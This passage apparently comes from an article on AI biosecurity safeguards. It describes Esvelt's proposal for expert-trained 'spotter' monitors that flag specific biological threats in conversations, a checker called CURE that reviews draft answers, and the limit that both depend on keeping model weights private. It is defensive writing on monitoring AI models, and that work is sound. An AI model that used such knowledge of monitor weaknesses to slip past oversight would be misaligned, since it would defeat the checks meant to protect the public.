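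A developer could use a separate system to recognise threats. As part of his proposal for testing new models, Esvelt suggests that leading biologists train "spotter" models to look for one specific threat in conversations and raise an alarm. A similar monitor could protect the main model in everyday use without restoring the hazardous knowledge to it. Like CURE, the system that checks draft answers, this would work only while the developer keeps the main model's weights private. The monitor would also need guarding because it contains the removed knowledge.
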